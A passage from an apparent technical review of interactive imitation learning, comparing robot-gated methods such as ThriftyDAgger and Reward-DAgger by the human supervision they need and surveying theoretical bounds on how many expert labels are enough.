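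The corrections took little time. The robot's controls recorded one human action per second, so ThriftyDAgger's 347 actions took just under six minutes, about 46 seconds more than HG-DAgger's 301. ThriftyDAgger made 27 requests, and the person using HG-DAgger intervened 31 times. ThriftyDAgger's advantage was that the person did not have to decide when to step in, which matters only if they can do something else between requests.

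### How slow must a switch be?

ThriftyDAgger tends to make few requests but keep the expert for a long time. Supervisor burden amounts to the number of interventions times the switching delay $L$, plus the number of human actions, so whether this saves effort depends on $L$.

In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger used an average of 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful training attempt, while LazyDAgger used 1.46 and 13.2. Their costs are equal when

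$$0.88L + 43.6 = 1.46L + 13.2,$$

which gives $L = 30.4/0.58$, or about 52 steps. ThriftyDAgger costs less only if a switch costs more than that. Against SafeDAgger, with 3.89 interventions and 19.8 human actions, the break-even delay is only about 8 steps. These delays are arithmetic on the published averages and don't appear in the paper.

Participants in the user study described below took about two seconds per action, so 52 steps would take about 104 seconds and 8 steps about 16 seconds. Turning to another screen usually takes less than 104 seconds, but walking across a warehouse and working out what has gone wrong might take longer.

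However, these averages leave out failed attempts. LazyDAgger failed in 30 of its 67 training attempts and ThriftyDAgger in 10 of 86. The next table repeats the calculation with totals for the whole run, then with those totals divided by the number of successes.

| ThriftyDAgger compared with | Successful attempts only | Whole run | Whole run, per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeDAgger | 8 steps | 10 steps | 4 steps |
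| LazyDAgger | 52 steps | Never cheaper | 25 steps |
| HG-DAgger, ignoring watching | 38 steps | 61 steps | 88 steps |

Over the whole run, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests and LazyDAgger 82, so ThriftyDAgger took more expert time however long each switch took. If the attempts are only practice, total expert time is the right measure, and the extra time produced a policy that succeeded 73 times in 100 instead of 48. If the robot does useful work while it learns, expert time per success is a fairer measure.

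The HG-DAgger row is too kind to HG-DAgger, because it leaves out the 8,295 steps in which the person was watching the robot.

### Ten people, three robots and a card game

The user study measured the burden of watching the robots. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. They tried all four gates in random order, for 350 steps each.

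With the three robot-gated methods, participants played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs, until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. They then switched screens and helped the robots in the order the requests had arrived. With HG-DAgger, participants played no game. They watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to take over.

| Gate | Rings threaded | Interventions | Human actions | Pairs found | Seconds in control | Session length |
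|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | 533 | 793 s |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 448 | 613 s |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 415 | 610 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 365 | 626 s |

Hoque and colleagues summarise this in their abstract as an 80% gain in robot performance (9.2 rings compared with 5.1) and a 58% gain in human performance (33.0 pairs compared with 20.9).

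Ten people are enough to support both claims. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the gap in rings is about five times its standard error and the gap in pairs is more than three times. Some smaller differences could easily be due to chance, including the time in control compared with LazyDAgger (365 seconds against 415) and the number of human actions compared with HG-DAgger (179 against 198).

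Most of the saving over human gating comes from the time between interventions, when the person doesn't have to watch the robots. HG-DAgger needed the person's attention for the whole session, and its sessions were longer, partly because the simulator needed more computation to show all three robots. ThriftyDAgger needed the person's attention for 365 of 626 seconds. Three robots still took up 58% of one person's time, so that person couldn't have handled many more.

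The robots also got more done with ThriftyDAgger, probably because it is hard for a person to watch three at once. In the earlier ring test with a single robot, the person using HG-DAgger rescued all 83 training attempts, while ThriftyDAgger's combined system completed 76 of 86. A person who can give one robot full attention may well be better than ThriftyDAgger at deciding when to take over.

Participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger as less demanding and less frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They complained that SafeDAgger kept calling them back in nearly identical situations, which left little time for the game. But each session lasted only about ten minutes, so the study can't show whether people would respond as promptly after a whole shift.

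### The 2026 re-test on real robots

Li and colleagues later compared ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger with their own gate, Reward-DAgger, which calls the expert when a reward model estimates that progress has fallen or stalled. They tested the methods on a real robot arm, with tasks that involved stacking blocks, putting a marker in a cup, moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and taking a towel and screwdriver out of a basket. The learner was a large pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA), and a human operated the arm during interventions.

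This comparison uses the same amount of expert data for every gate. Each policy trained for two rounds, and each round had 1,500 human actions, which is only 100 seconds of human control at 15 actions a second. After taking over, the expert kept control until the attempt ended, so the re-test leaves out ThriftyDAgger's rule for handing control back.

Li and colleagues also report the return on human effort (ROHE), but calculate it differently from Fleet-DAgger. They divide the success rate with help by one plus the share of attempts in which the robot asks for help. Each entry below gives ROHE before training, after one round and after two.

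| Task | Gate | Unaided success (%) | ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | Reward-DAgger | 65, 75, 80 | 0.667, 0.731, 0.643 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 65, 70, 55 | 0.606, 0.556, 0.513 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 65, 75, 70 | 0.588, 0.783, 0.600 |
| Marker into cup | Reward-DAgger | 20, 30, 40 | 0.541, 0.533, 0.588 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 20, 25, 25 | 0.526, 0.474, 0.424 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 20, 35, 40 | 0.548, 0.435, 0.478 |
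| Bread into bowl | Reward-DAgger | 35, 40, 45 | 0.594, 0.606, 0.645 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 35, 35, 50 | 0.559, 0.500, 0.526 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 35, 20, 30 | 0.500, 0.346, 0.528 |
| Empty the basket | Reward-DAgger | 75, 85, 90 | 0.588, 0.714, 0.769 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 75, 70, 80 | 0.526, 0.486, 0.563 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 75, 70, 80 | 0.545, 0.613, 0.773 |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes the rate by 5 percentage points. ThriftyDAgger's fall from 65% to 55% at stacking is a difference of two attempts, and its rise from 35% to 50% with the bread is a difference of three. Both differences are too small to tell us much about the method.

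Success rose by an average of 15 points across the four tasks with Reward-DAgger, 6 with Diff-DAgger and 4 with ThriftyDAgger. Reward-DAgger finished with 51 successes and ThriftyDAgger with 42, out of 80 each, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. ThriftyDAgger's small gain would be consistent with its earlier advantage having come largely from extra labels, but the learner and the rule for returning control were also different.

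Li and colleagues used more attempts in their simulated tests, with 100 per policy and three training runs. They trained on four household tasks, with a stronger policy as the expert. Reward-DAgger had the highest final success rate on two tasks and was competitive on the other two.

On the real robot, the methods differ most clearly in how often the robot asked for help under each gate. Because each policy had only 20 attempts, the final ROHE values for Reward-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger each fit only one combination of successes and attempts with a help request. ThriftyDAgger's 0.513 at stacking, for example, must be 20/39, meaning the robot asked for help in 19 of 20 attempts and all 20 counted as successes with help. Yet the same policy completed 11 of the 20 alone, so at least 10 of the requests were unnecessary.

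By the same calculation, across all four tasks, ThriftyDAgger asked for help in 62 of 80 attempts in the final round and Reward-DAgger in 39. At least 26 of ThriftyDAgger's requests came in attempts that would have succeeded without help, compared with at least 10 of Reward-DAgger's. Diff-DAgger made fewer requests but missed more failures. It made either 26 or 31 requests; the count is uncertain because one of its values fits two pairs of numbers.

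In these evaluation attempts, when the gate triggered a request for help, an annotator judged whether the situation was still recoverable. If it was, the attempt counted as a success with help. No expert took over, so this scoring assumes that the expert would have rescued every situation judged recoverable. Li and colleagues don't say whether the annotator knew which gate had triggered the request.

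Handing every attempt to a perfect expert gives a ROHE of 0.5, so several of the values for ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger are worse than not using the robot at all. A robot that never asks for help scores its unaided success rate, so Reward-DAgger's final stacking policy would have scored 0.80 with the gate switched off, compared with 0.643 with it on. The gate would probably still be worth using in a factory where each dropped block causes expensive damage.

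The result may also depend on the reward model. When Li and colleagues replaced Robometer-4B with RynnValue-4B and kept the same settings, final success fell from 80% to 70% at stacking and from 40% to 25% with the marker. These differences are again only two and three attempts.

### Other robots, and the missing cars

*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler request rule. A model checks from camera images whether the current step of the task is complete, and the robot asks for help if the step runs past a time limit. The robot can then rewind by up to three seconds before the operator corrects it.

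The robot learned to assemble a sandwich, insert a connector, heat food in a microwave and type. Its scores were similar to those achieved with other data-collection methods, with 44.5% of the recorded frames. But fewer frames don't necessarily mean less human time. In the early rounds, the policy failed so often that an operator mainly watched a single robot and intervened as soon as it made a mistake.

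ARMADA, which compares each attempt with stored demonstrations, also requires human work that isn't included in its reported share of human control. Yu and colleagues begin every round with 30 attempts to calibrate the alarm, adjusting its threshold after missed failures and false alarms. Somebody has to judge those attempts before people can rely on the alarm instead of watching.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix a failure automatically before calling the operator. A vision-language model compares recent images with the starting scene. If something has fallen over or become stuck, a separate recovery policy tries to correct it, for example by pushing down a ring caught on a peg. The operator takes over if this fails, if the robot has no suitable recovery skill, or if the robot has stalled without disturbing the scene.

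In one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. The fall is too large to be due to chance, but with only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be about a third. The recoveries and the retraining both contributed to the fall. Liu and colleagues didn't compare how much human time their gate used with how much any other gate would use.

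A later session gives a better idea of the workload. Four robot stations ran for 14 minutes, and human control accounted for 11% of the total station time. The operator was therefore controlling a robot for about six minutes, or 44% of the session. Each robot needed considerably less human control than in the ThriftyDAgger user study, but the tasks, policies and operators were all different.

There appears to be no published result from 2025 or 2026 in which a real car requested expert takeovers and learned from them. Cai and colleagues tested their robot-gated method, AIM, in a driving simulator with neural networks as experts. The older HG-DAgger study used a real car, an MG-GS, but a human decided when to take over.

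*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) comes closest. It reports on a real vehicle trained by reinforcement learning with human takeovers. People took over often during the first 10,000 steps, and again at around 50,000, when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles made the route harder. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone. The falling takeover rate shows that the policy improved, but not how much supervision a robot gate could have saved.

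### Why the savings can't be pooled

The table collects the main results, including those from earlier sections.

| Method | Task | Expert | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Simulated highway driving | Script | Queries, compared with DAgger | Up to 39 times fewer |
| LazyDAgger | Folding cloth, real robot | Human | Context switches in ten trials, compared with SafeDAgger | 21 instead of 53 |
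| ThriftyDAgger | Routing a cable, real robot | Human | Human actions in training, compared with HG-DAgger | 347 instead of 301 (no saving) |
| ThriftyDAgger | Threading rings, three simulated robots | Ten volunteers | Share of the session needing attention, compared with HG-DAgger | 58% instead of 100% |
| Fleet-DAgger | Three tasks, 100 simulated robots | Trained policies | ROHE, compared with other allocation rules | Up to 8.8 times higher |
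| He and colleagues' gate | Four tasks, real robot | Human | Share of steps supplied by the human | About 8% |
| Genie Centurion | Four tasks, real robot | Human | Frames needed for a similar score | 44.5% of the frames |
| ARMADA | Four tasks, real robot | Human | Fall in the share of human control, compared with Sirius | 23.3 points instead of 8.8 |
| Reward-DAgger | Four tasks, real robot | Human | Attempts with a request in the final round, compared with ThriftyDAgger | 39 instead of 62, out of 80 |
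| Recova | Drawing a tile, real robot | Human | Episodes with a takeover, first and fourth rounds | 7 of 8, then 0 of 7 |

These results can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The Reward-DAgger test counts each takeover once, whether the expert drives for five seconds or fifty. LazyDAgger's figure is the number of switches, regardless of how long the person worked between them. Converting either into minutes would require the length of each intervention and the delay of each switch, and most of the studies don't report both.

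The baselines vary just as much. SafeDAgger's factor of 39 looks so large partly because its baseline, DAgger, requires a label in every state. HG-DAgger already collects few labels, so a robot gate can improve on it mainly by removing the need for the expert to watch. The rows with scripts or trained policies as experts also provide little evidence of how much interruptions burden a person.

The policies also ended up with different success rates. A gate can always save time by requesting less help and producing a worse policy, as LazyDAgger's did in the ring task compared with ThriftyDAgger's. A fair comparison would measure the minutes of human attention needed to reach a fixed success rate, including initial demonstrations, watching, resets and calibration. The ThriftyDAgger user study comes closest because it timed its participants, but it measured how well they could run three robots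 for ten minutes, not how long it took to train one.

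## How few expert labels are enough in theory?

An experiment can show how much expert help a method used, but not whether a better rule for requesting help would have needed less. Theorists study this through query complexity, the number of expert labels a learner needs for its policy to perform, with high probability, within a chosen margin of the expert. This number depends on the assumptions made about the expert and on what counts as one query. Some results seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions of a query.

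### The classical bounds

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a drive of $T$ steps under policy $\pi$, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 theorem for behaviour cloning, as Ross and colleagues restate it, is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_H) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_H$ is the expert, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states. If $\varepsilon$ is instead measured on the learner's own states, the last term becomes $uT\varepsilon$.

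To define $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost, let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the rest of the drive if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert drives from then on. The recoverability condition is

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi_H(s)) \le u$$

for every action and every state the learner can reach. A wide verge keeps $u$ small, and a cliff makes it large.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. At each stage, the learner drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the learner errs at that step, and then it adds at most $u$. After $T$ such moves the learner drives every step, so the extra cost is at most $u$ times the expected number of errors, $T\varepsilon$.

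### Why retraining on all the data works

The $uT\varepsilon$ bound requires a policy that makes few errors in the states it visits, but those states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues address this by treating DAgger as an online learning problem, where a learner commits to a choice each round before finding out how good it is.

In round $i$, policy $\pi_i$ drives. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average error that any policy $\pi$ would make on the states $\pi_i$ visited. An online learning method is called no-regret if, over $K$ rounds,

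$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i(\pi_i) - \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_K,$$

with $\gamma_K$ shrinking to zero as $K$ grows. The first term averages each policy's error on its own states, which is the quantity the bound needs. The second is the error of the best single policy in hindsight. If that policy errs in 0.5% of all the states visited and $\gamma_K$ is 0.3%, the average in the first term is at most 0.8%, so at least one of the $K$ policies errs in no more than 0.8% of its own states.

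DAgger trains each new policy on all the data collected so far. This is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, so one more round of data can't move its lowest point very far. The losses of deep networks don't have this shape, so the no-regret proof doesn't strictly cover the networks that most gated methods train.

The bounds are also far too pessimistic to use for planning. With a fixed number of drives per round, the published guarantee requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. For a kart lap of 1,000 steps and $u = 5$, that is about 25 million rounds. In the experiment, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

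### Borrowing from active learning

DAgger has the expert label every state the learner visits. In ordinary classification, a learner that chooses which examples to have labelled can need far fewer labels. Suppose a driver brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance between 0 and 100 metres. To find that distance to within 10 centimetres, a learner that always requests a label at the middle of the remaining range needs 10 labels, while one that gets labels at random distances needs roughly 1,000. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of labels grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the learner chooses the distances and with $1/\varepsilon$ when they are random.

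*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) adapted this to imitation. An ordinary active learner picks its questions from a large pool of relevant unlabelled examples that can be collected without the expert. In imitation, the relevant examples are the states the expert visits, and finding those requires the expert to perform the task. The paper's algorithm, RAIL, instead uses the states the learner visits. In each of $T$ rounds, an active learner chooses questions from the states that the previous policy reached in a simulator. After $t$ rounds, the policy probably agrees with the expert for at least the first $t$ steps, so after $T$ rounds it probably agrees for the whole task.

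To keep the extra cost below ε with probability $1-\delta$, RAIL needs

$$T\cdot N_a\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T^3},\frac{\delta}{T}\right)\quad\text{labels, compared with}\quad T\cdot N_p\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T^2},\delta\right)$$

for behaviour cloning. $N_a$ and $N_p$ are the numbers of labels that active and ordinary learners need in plain classification, for the error rate and failure probability in brackets. Take $T = 100$ and an allowed extra cost of 1, and ignore constants and δ. If active learning needs only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, RAIL needs about 100 × 20 = 2,000, and behaviour cloning needs 100 × 10,000, or a million. (The paper prints a logarithm for behaviour cloning too, but this looks like a misprint, since it gives $N_p$ as $O(1/\varepsilon)$.)

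The saving is this large only for kinds of policy that active learning handles well. RAIL also needs a simulator in which bad policies can fail without causing harm.

Judah and colleagues tested a more practical version that asks one question at a time. It trains a committee of five policies and asks about a state that the learner is likely to visit and on which the policies disagree. Balancing a pole on a cart took 30 to 35 labels, compared with about 100 when the expert labelled its own path. Committees that ignored how common a state was did worse, and did very badly at balancing a bicycle. When the committee could ask about any possible state, it wasted questions on states where the pole had already fallen. A learner using Chernova and Veloso's confidence-based gate also learned quickly, but it became confident too early and stopped asking while its policy was still mediocre.

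### Asking only while the answer is in doubt

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that decides at each state whether to ask the expert, as a gate does, and proves a limit on the number of requests. The rule also allows for an expert who sometimes gives the wrong answer.

With two actions, left and right, let $f^*(x)$ be the probability that the expert says "right" in state $x$ minus the probability of "left". Its size, $|f^*(x)|$, is the expert's margin. An expert who says "right" 80% of the time has a margin of 0.6. The learner has its own estimate $f_t(x)$, and it calculates $\Delta_t(x)$, the largest difference at $x$ between this estimate and any other function that stays close to the learner's predictions on the states labelled so far. The learner asks if

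$$|f_t(x)| \le \Delta_t(x).$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.6. If $\Delta_t$ is 0.3, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the expert must favour "right" and the learner doesn't ask. If $\Delta_t$ is 0.7, the true value could be slightly negative, so the learner asks. With high probability, the learner therefore correctly identifies the expert's preferred action in every state where it doesn't ask. With more than two actions, the learner compares the top action's lead over the runner-up with a multiple of $\Delta_t$.

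For squared loss, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of requests is at most of order

$$T L_m + \frac{T}{m^2}\sum_{h=1}^{T} R_h\,d_h$$

for whichever margin level $m$ gives the smallest total. To define $L_m$, imagine an ideal driver who always takes the expert's preferred action. $L_m$ counts the steps, over all drives, at which this driver would be in a state with a margin of $m$ or less. $R_h$ measures how hard the expert's answers at step $h$ are to predict, and for a finite set of candidate functions it is about the logarithm of their number. The eluder dimension, $d_h$, is roughly the length of the longest series of states in which each can still surprise a learner that knows the answers to all the earlier ones. The extra cost of the learner's mistakes has a similar bound without $d_h$.

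If the ideal driver never meets a state with a small margin, $L_m$ is zero and the number of requests hardly grows with the number of drives. The margin matters only in states this driver would visit, so an expert can be unsure what to do in a skid without weakening the bound, as long as the ideal driver never skids.

### A case with few labels, and one with no saving

Suppose a car meets 1,000 boxes, one at a time, at random positions across the road. The expert driver passes on the right if a box is left of some cutoff near the middle, and on the left otherwise. Because the driver always follows this rule, the learner needs to ask only when two cutoffs that fit all the labels so far would give different answers. This happens only if the new box is closer to the cutoff than every earlier box on its side. The $t$-th box has a chance of about $2/t$ of being that close, so the learner makes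 about 14 requests on average for 1,000 boxes and 18 for 10,000.

The order of the boxes matters, though, because if they came steadily closer to the cutoff, the learner would have to ask about every one. The bound above holds even for such an order, and Sekhari and colleagues prove a better bound for single decisions when the states arrive at random.

Now suppose the car follows a route with 1,000 junctions, and the driver goes straight on at all of them except possibly one, where the driver turns. Only 1,001 policies are possible, but a label at one junction gives almost no information about the next. If there is no turn, a learner on its first trip has to ask at all 1,000 junctions, so choosing when to ask saves no labels. Sekhari and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For some problems with a million decisions, any learner that asks fewer than 1,000 times will make mistakes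 that add up to a total loss of at least about 1,000.

Selective querying also saves no labels where the expert has no preference. If drivers pass a box on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the margin is zero. The learner's estimate then stays within $\Delta_t$ of zero however many labels it gets, so it asks the expert every time, even though either side is fine. Ensemble gates have the same problem when there are two acceptable routes.

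When the expert is noisy, recorded demonstrations can be almost useless. Sekhari and colleagues construct tasks in which a learner that can't interact with the expert needs twice as many demonstrations for each extra step. For example, a driver who takes the intended action three times in four gets through 20 steps without an error in only about one drive in 315, so recordings rarely show where an error-free drive would lead.

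### Can behaviour cloning do just as well?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reaches a very different conclusion. The two results don't conflict, because Foster and colleagues compare the learner with the expert as the expert actually drives, mistakes included, while Sekhari and colleagues compare it with the ideal driver. A learner can faithfully copy a clumsy driver from recordings and still drive very differently from how that driver meant to.

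Foster and colleagues train with logarithmic loss, which charges the policy $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the expert's recorded action. This is already the standard way to train language models. If the expert is deterministic and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's, then with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{extra cost} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2B/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $B$ is the number of candidate policies and $R$ is the most a whole drive can cost. If each step can cost 1, $R$ equals $T$, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task and not with its square.

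A simplified version of the argument shows why the extra factor of $T$ disappears. Suppose all the candidate policies are deterministic, and one of them departs from the expert at least once in a fraction $p$ of drives. The chance that it matches the expert throughout $n$ recorded drives is $(1-p)^n$. With a million candidates and 1,000 drives, the chance that at least one policy with $p$ above 1.7% matches the expert in every drive is under 5%. The length of the drive doesn't appear in this calculation, because one wrong action anywhere in a drive is enough to rule a policy out.

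It also doesn't matter that the recordings show only the expert's states. Until the learner first departs from the expert, the two are on the same path, so the chance of a departure is the same whoever is driving. The learner may drive badly after that, but it loses at most $R$ per drive, in at most 1.7% of drives.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this in general. They describe a problem with two states, two actions and $u = 1$ in which every learner has an extra cost of at least order $T/n$, even if the expert labels every step of the learner's drives.

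These results depend on two conditions. The first is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it needed a separate rule for each step, $\ln B$ would grow with $T$ and the quadratic growth would return, while DAgger could still avoid it. Almost all robot policies meet this condition.

The second condition, that the candidates include the expert's own policy, is much harder to meet. A camera-only network can't represent the policy of a driver who reacts to a siren. If the best candidate has an error rate of $\varepsilon_0$ on the expert's states, the bound for ordinary behaviour cloning includes a term $RT\varepsilon_0$, which more recordings can't reduce. This may be why extra recorded laps didn't help the linear controller in the kart experiment, and why only the linear learner gained from DAgger-style labels in Laskey and colleagues' grid worlds.

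In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, which guarantees the second condition. The learner's shortfall did not grow with task length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a bracket-matching task, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complicated policy.

Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in some practical problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is very hard to copy but the second is easy. Behaviour cloning has to learn the hard move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn to correct it at the second step.

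### Counting labels instead of drives

Foster and colleagues measure expert help in whole labelled drives, so a drive in which the learner asks for a single label counts the same as one in which it asks for a thousand. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each labelled state instead, and interaction then has a clear advantage when $u$ is small.

Their algorithm, STAGGER, lets the current policy drive, picks one state at random from the drive, asks the expert to label it and updates the policy. After $N$ labels, the extra cost is at most about $uT\ln B/N$. The table assumes a drive of $T = 1{,}000$ steps that can each cost 1, $u = 5$, $B = 1{,}000{,}000$ candidate policies and an extra cost of at most 10. Its figures leave out constants and δ.

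| Method | Bound on extra cost | Drives needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | $RT\ln B/n$ | 1.4 million | 1.4 billion |
| Behaviour cloning, logarithmic loss | $R\ln B/n$ | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
| DAgger, every state labelled | $uT\ln B/n$ | 6,900 | 6.9 million |
| STAGGER, one label per drive | $uT\ln B/N$ | 6,900 | 6,900 |

STAGGER needs as many drives as DAgger but only a thousandth of the labels. Labels from the same drive are less useful than they seem, because the policy can't adapt until the drive is over.

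Li and Zhang count each interactive label as $C$ recorded ones. In the example, STAGGER has the lower total as long as $C$ is below about $R/u$, or 200. If calling a person takes 30 steps of delay plus one for the label, $C$ is 31, well below that limit. But the theory doesn't count the robot's own driving, and 6,900 unsupervised drives with half-trained policies would be out of the question for a real car. It also assumes that the expert labels one state at a time. Li and Zhang acknowledge that correcting a short stretch may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately, and they leave that case for later work.

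In tests on four simulated bodies, with neural networks as experts, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones.

Practical gates nearly always start from recorded demonstrations, and so does Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER. It discards every policy that contradicts the recordings, then queries the expert for labels as before. Its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee from either source of data alone, and can be much better than both.

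Li and Zhang show this with a task in which an expert drives along a cliff edge and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action at the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits, where the car stays stuck unless it has learned how to leave. Behaviour cloning never learns this. STAGGER starts with no knowledge and keeps going over the cliff before it can learn much else. With enough recordings to cover the cliff edge, WARM-STAGGER needs only a few labels in the rest area. Li and Zhang designed the task to favour this combination, but it is sensible to use recordings to teach the learner to avoid disasters and requests to teach it to handle recoverable situations that the expert never gets into.

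### When actions are continuous

Most of these proofs count the learner's action as correct only if it exactly matches the expert's, which makes little sense for steering. If the expert steers 0.170 and the learner 0.171, that counts as a disagreement, so even a learner that drives well will disagree with the expert at some point on practically every drive. The simplified argument for behaviour cloning then gives no useful bound.

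*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives cases in which error grows exponentially, so the problem is more than a technicality. However, Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with task length in a walking task that also has continuous actions. Their learner predicted a probability distribution over actions, so the logarithmic loss still made sense. Li and Zhang prove their results only for discrete actions and a deterministic expert, and acknowledge that their experiments with continuous control go beyond this theory.

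### Which assumptions do practical gates meet?

An ensemble gate is a rough version of Sekhari and colleagues' rule. Their $\Delta_t$ is the largest disagreement among all functions compatible with the labels, whereas an ensemble includes only about five of these functions and may miss the largest disagreement. The gate also compares disagreement with a fixed threshold instead of with how strongly the learner prefers its top action, so it may query the expert when the ensemble's members differ a good deal but all favour the same action.

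Risk gates could affect $u$, although they have no counterpart in the query rule. The $uT\varepsilon$ bound holds for any policy, including a learner and gate working together, and $u$ covers only states that this combination can reach. A gate that reliably calls the expert well before the cliff edge could therefore keep $u$ small. This benefit disappears if the finished policy drives without the gate.

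SafeDAgger's claim to inherit DAgger's guarantee relies on raising the threshold τ to a point where the algorithm would collect no labels. It is more useful to ask what holds at a fixed τ, since Zhang and Cho ran SafeDAgger that way.

If the classifier is perfect, every state it leaves unlabelled has a squared steering difference of at most τ, which was 0.0025 in the SafeDAgger experiment. This limits the current policy's error on those states without requiring any labels for them. But the no-regret argument also needs later policies to do well on the same states. SafeDAgger discards them, so retraining could make the policy worse there, and nothing in the new data would prevent it.

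The expert's takeovers also weaken DAgger's guarantee, because its proof requires the states visited in training to resemble those the learner reaches alone, and the two can differ once the expert has acted. In Zhang and Cho's tests of the first policy without traffic, the expert drove about 7% of the time. If those steps were spread at random, fewer than one in 1,000 stretches of 100 steps (just over three seconds of driving) would be free of expert control. Real takeovers come in clusters, but the proof still guarantees very little until the learner completes most drives without help.

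Finally, DAgger's bound for an arbitrary task cost requires a loss of at least 1 for every wrong action. A squared steering difference can be less than 1 for a wrong action, and it ignores braking. SafeDAgger's good results in simulation therefore support it better than the guarantee does.

A few extra labels could recover part of the guarantee. If the expert also labelled a random 1% of the states marked safe, and each of these labels got 100 times the usual weight in training, the data would again represent all the states visited, on average. ASkDAgger's random requests work in a similar way. The learner would still have to make some drives without takeovers to find out which states it reaches alone, and the gate is mainly there to prevent such drives.

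## What happens when the robot is wrong but sees no reason to ask?

Practical gates, unlike Sekhari and colleagues' query rule, come with no proof that they call the expert wherever the learner might be wrong. They can leave the learner in control during a confident error, meaning a mistake made while the gate's signal stays below its threshold.

A robot with a gate and an expert on call can still fail in three ways:

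- The gate never fires. The car drifts towards the kerb and the signal stays low the whole time.
- The gate fires too late. The request arrives when the glass has already left the gripper.
- The gate fires in time, but the expert can't see the problem. A remote operator looks at the same camera image as the learner, in which a van hides a cyclist, and hands control back.

A late request usually begins as a confident error. If the expert overlooks the problem, however, a more sensitive gate won't help.

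### Five copies that agree on the wrong angle

Suppose a line of trees follows the edge of the road in every recording, and the networks have learned to steer by the trees. At one bend, the road turns right but the trees continue straight. The expert would steer 0.30. Five copies of the policy output 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04.

The ensemble's predicted angles have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0002, the same as on the ordinary bend in the earlier ensemble example and far below the threshold of 0.01. The squared difference between the mean and the expert's angle is 0.28² = 0.0784, about 31 times the limit that SafeDAgger used. The car leaves the road without sending a request.

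With $a_H$ for the expert's action, the average squared error of the copies splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(a_i-a_H)^2=\sigma^2+(\bar a-a_H)^2.$$

An ensemble gate measures only the variance, $\sigma^2$, which here is 0.3% of the total. A mistake that all the copies share goes into the other term, which can't be calculated without the expert's action.

### Where confident errors come from

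Copies of a policy share mistakes because they share an architecture and most of their data. A random resample of a large set of recordings contains about 63% of the distinct images, so any pattern that appears in hundreds of images reaches all five copies. Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which the members of an ensemble learned similar functions. In their own tests, two copies disagreed more on a failed attempt than on a successful attempt at the same task only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Luck during the attempts accounts for part of this weak result.

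The trees in the example are a misleading cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not elsewhere. Keller and colleagues warn that high scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, may reflect memorised layouts and instructions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,258 failures of a large pretrained policy on a harder version of these tasks. In 37% of them, the robot acted on the wrong object. These failures occurred 5.8 seconds into the attempt on average, earlier than any other kind. The counts don't show what misled the policy, but a robot that moves directly to the wrong object may show no hesitation for a gate to detect.

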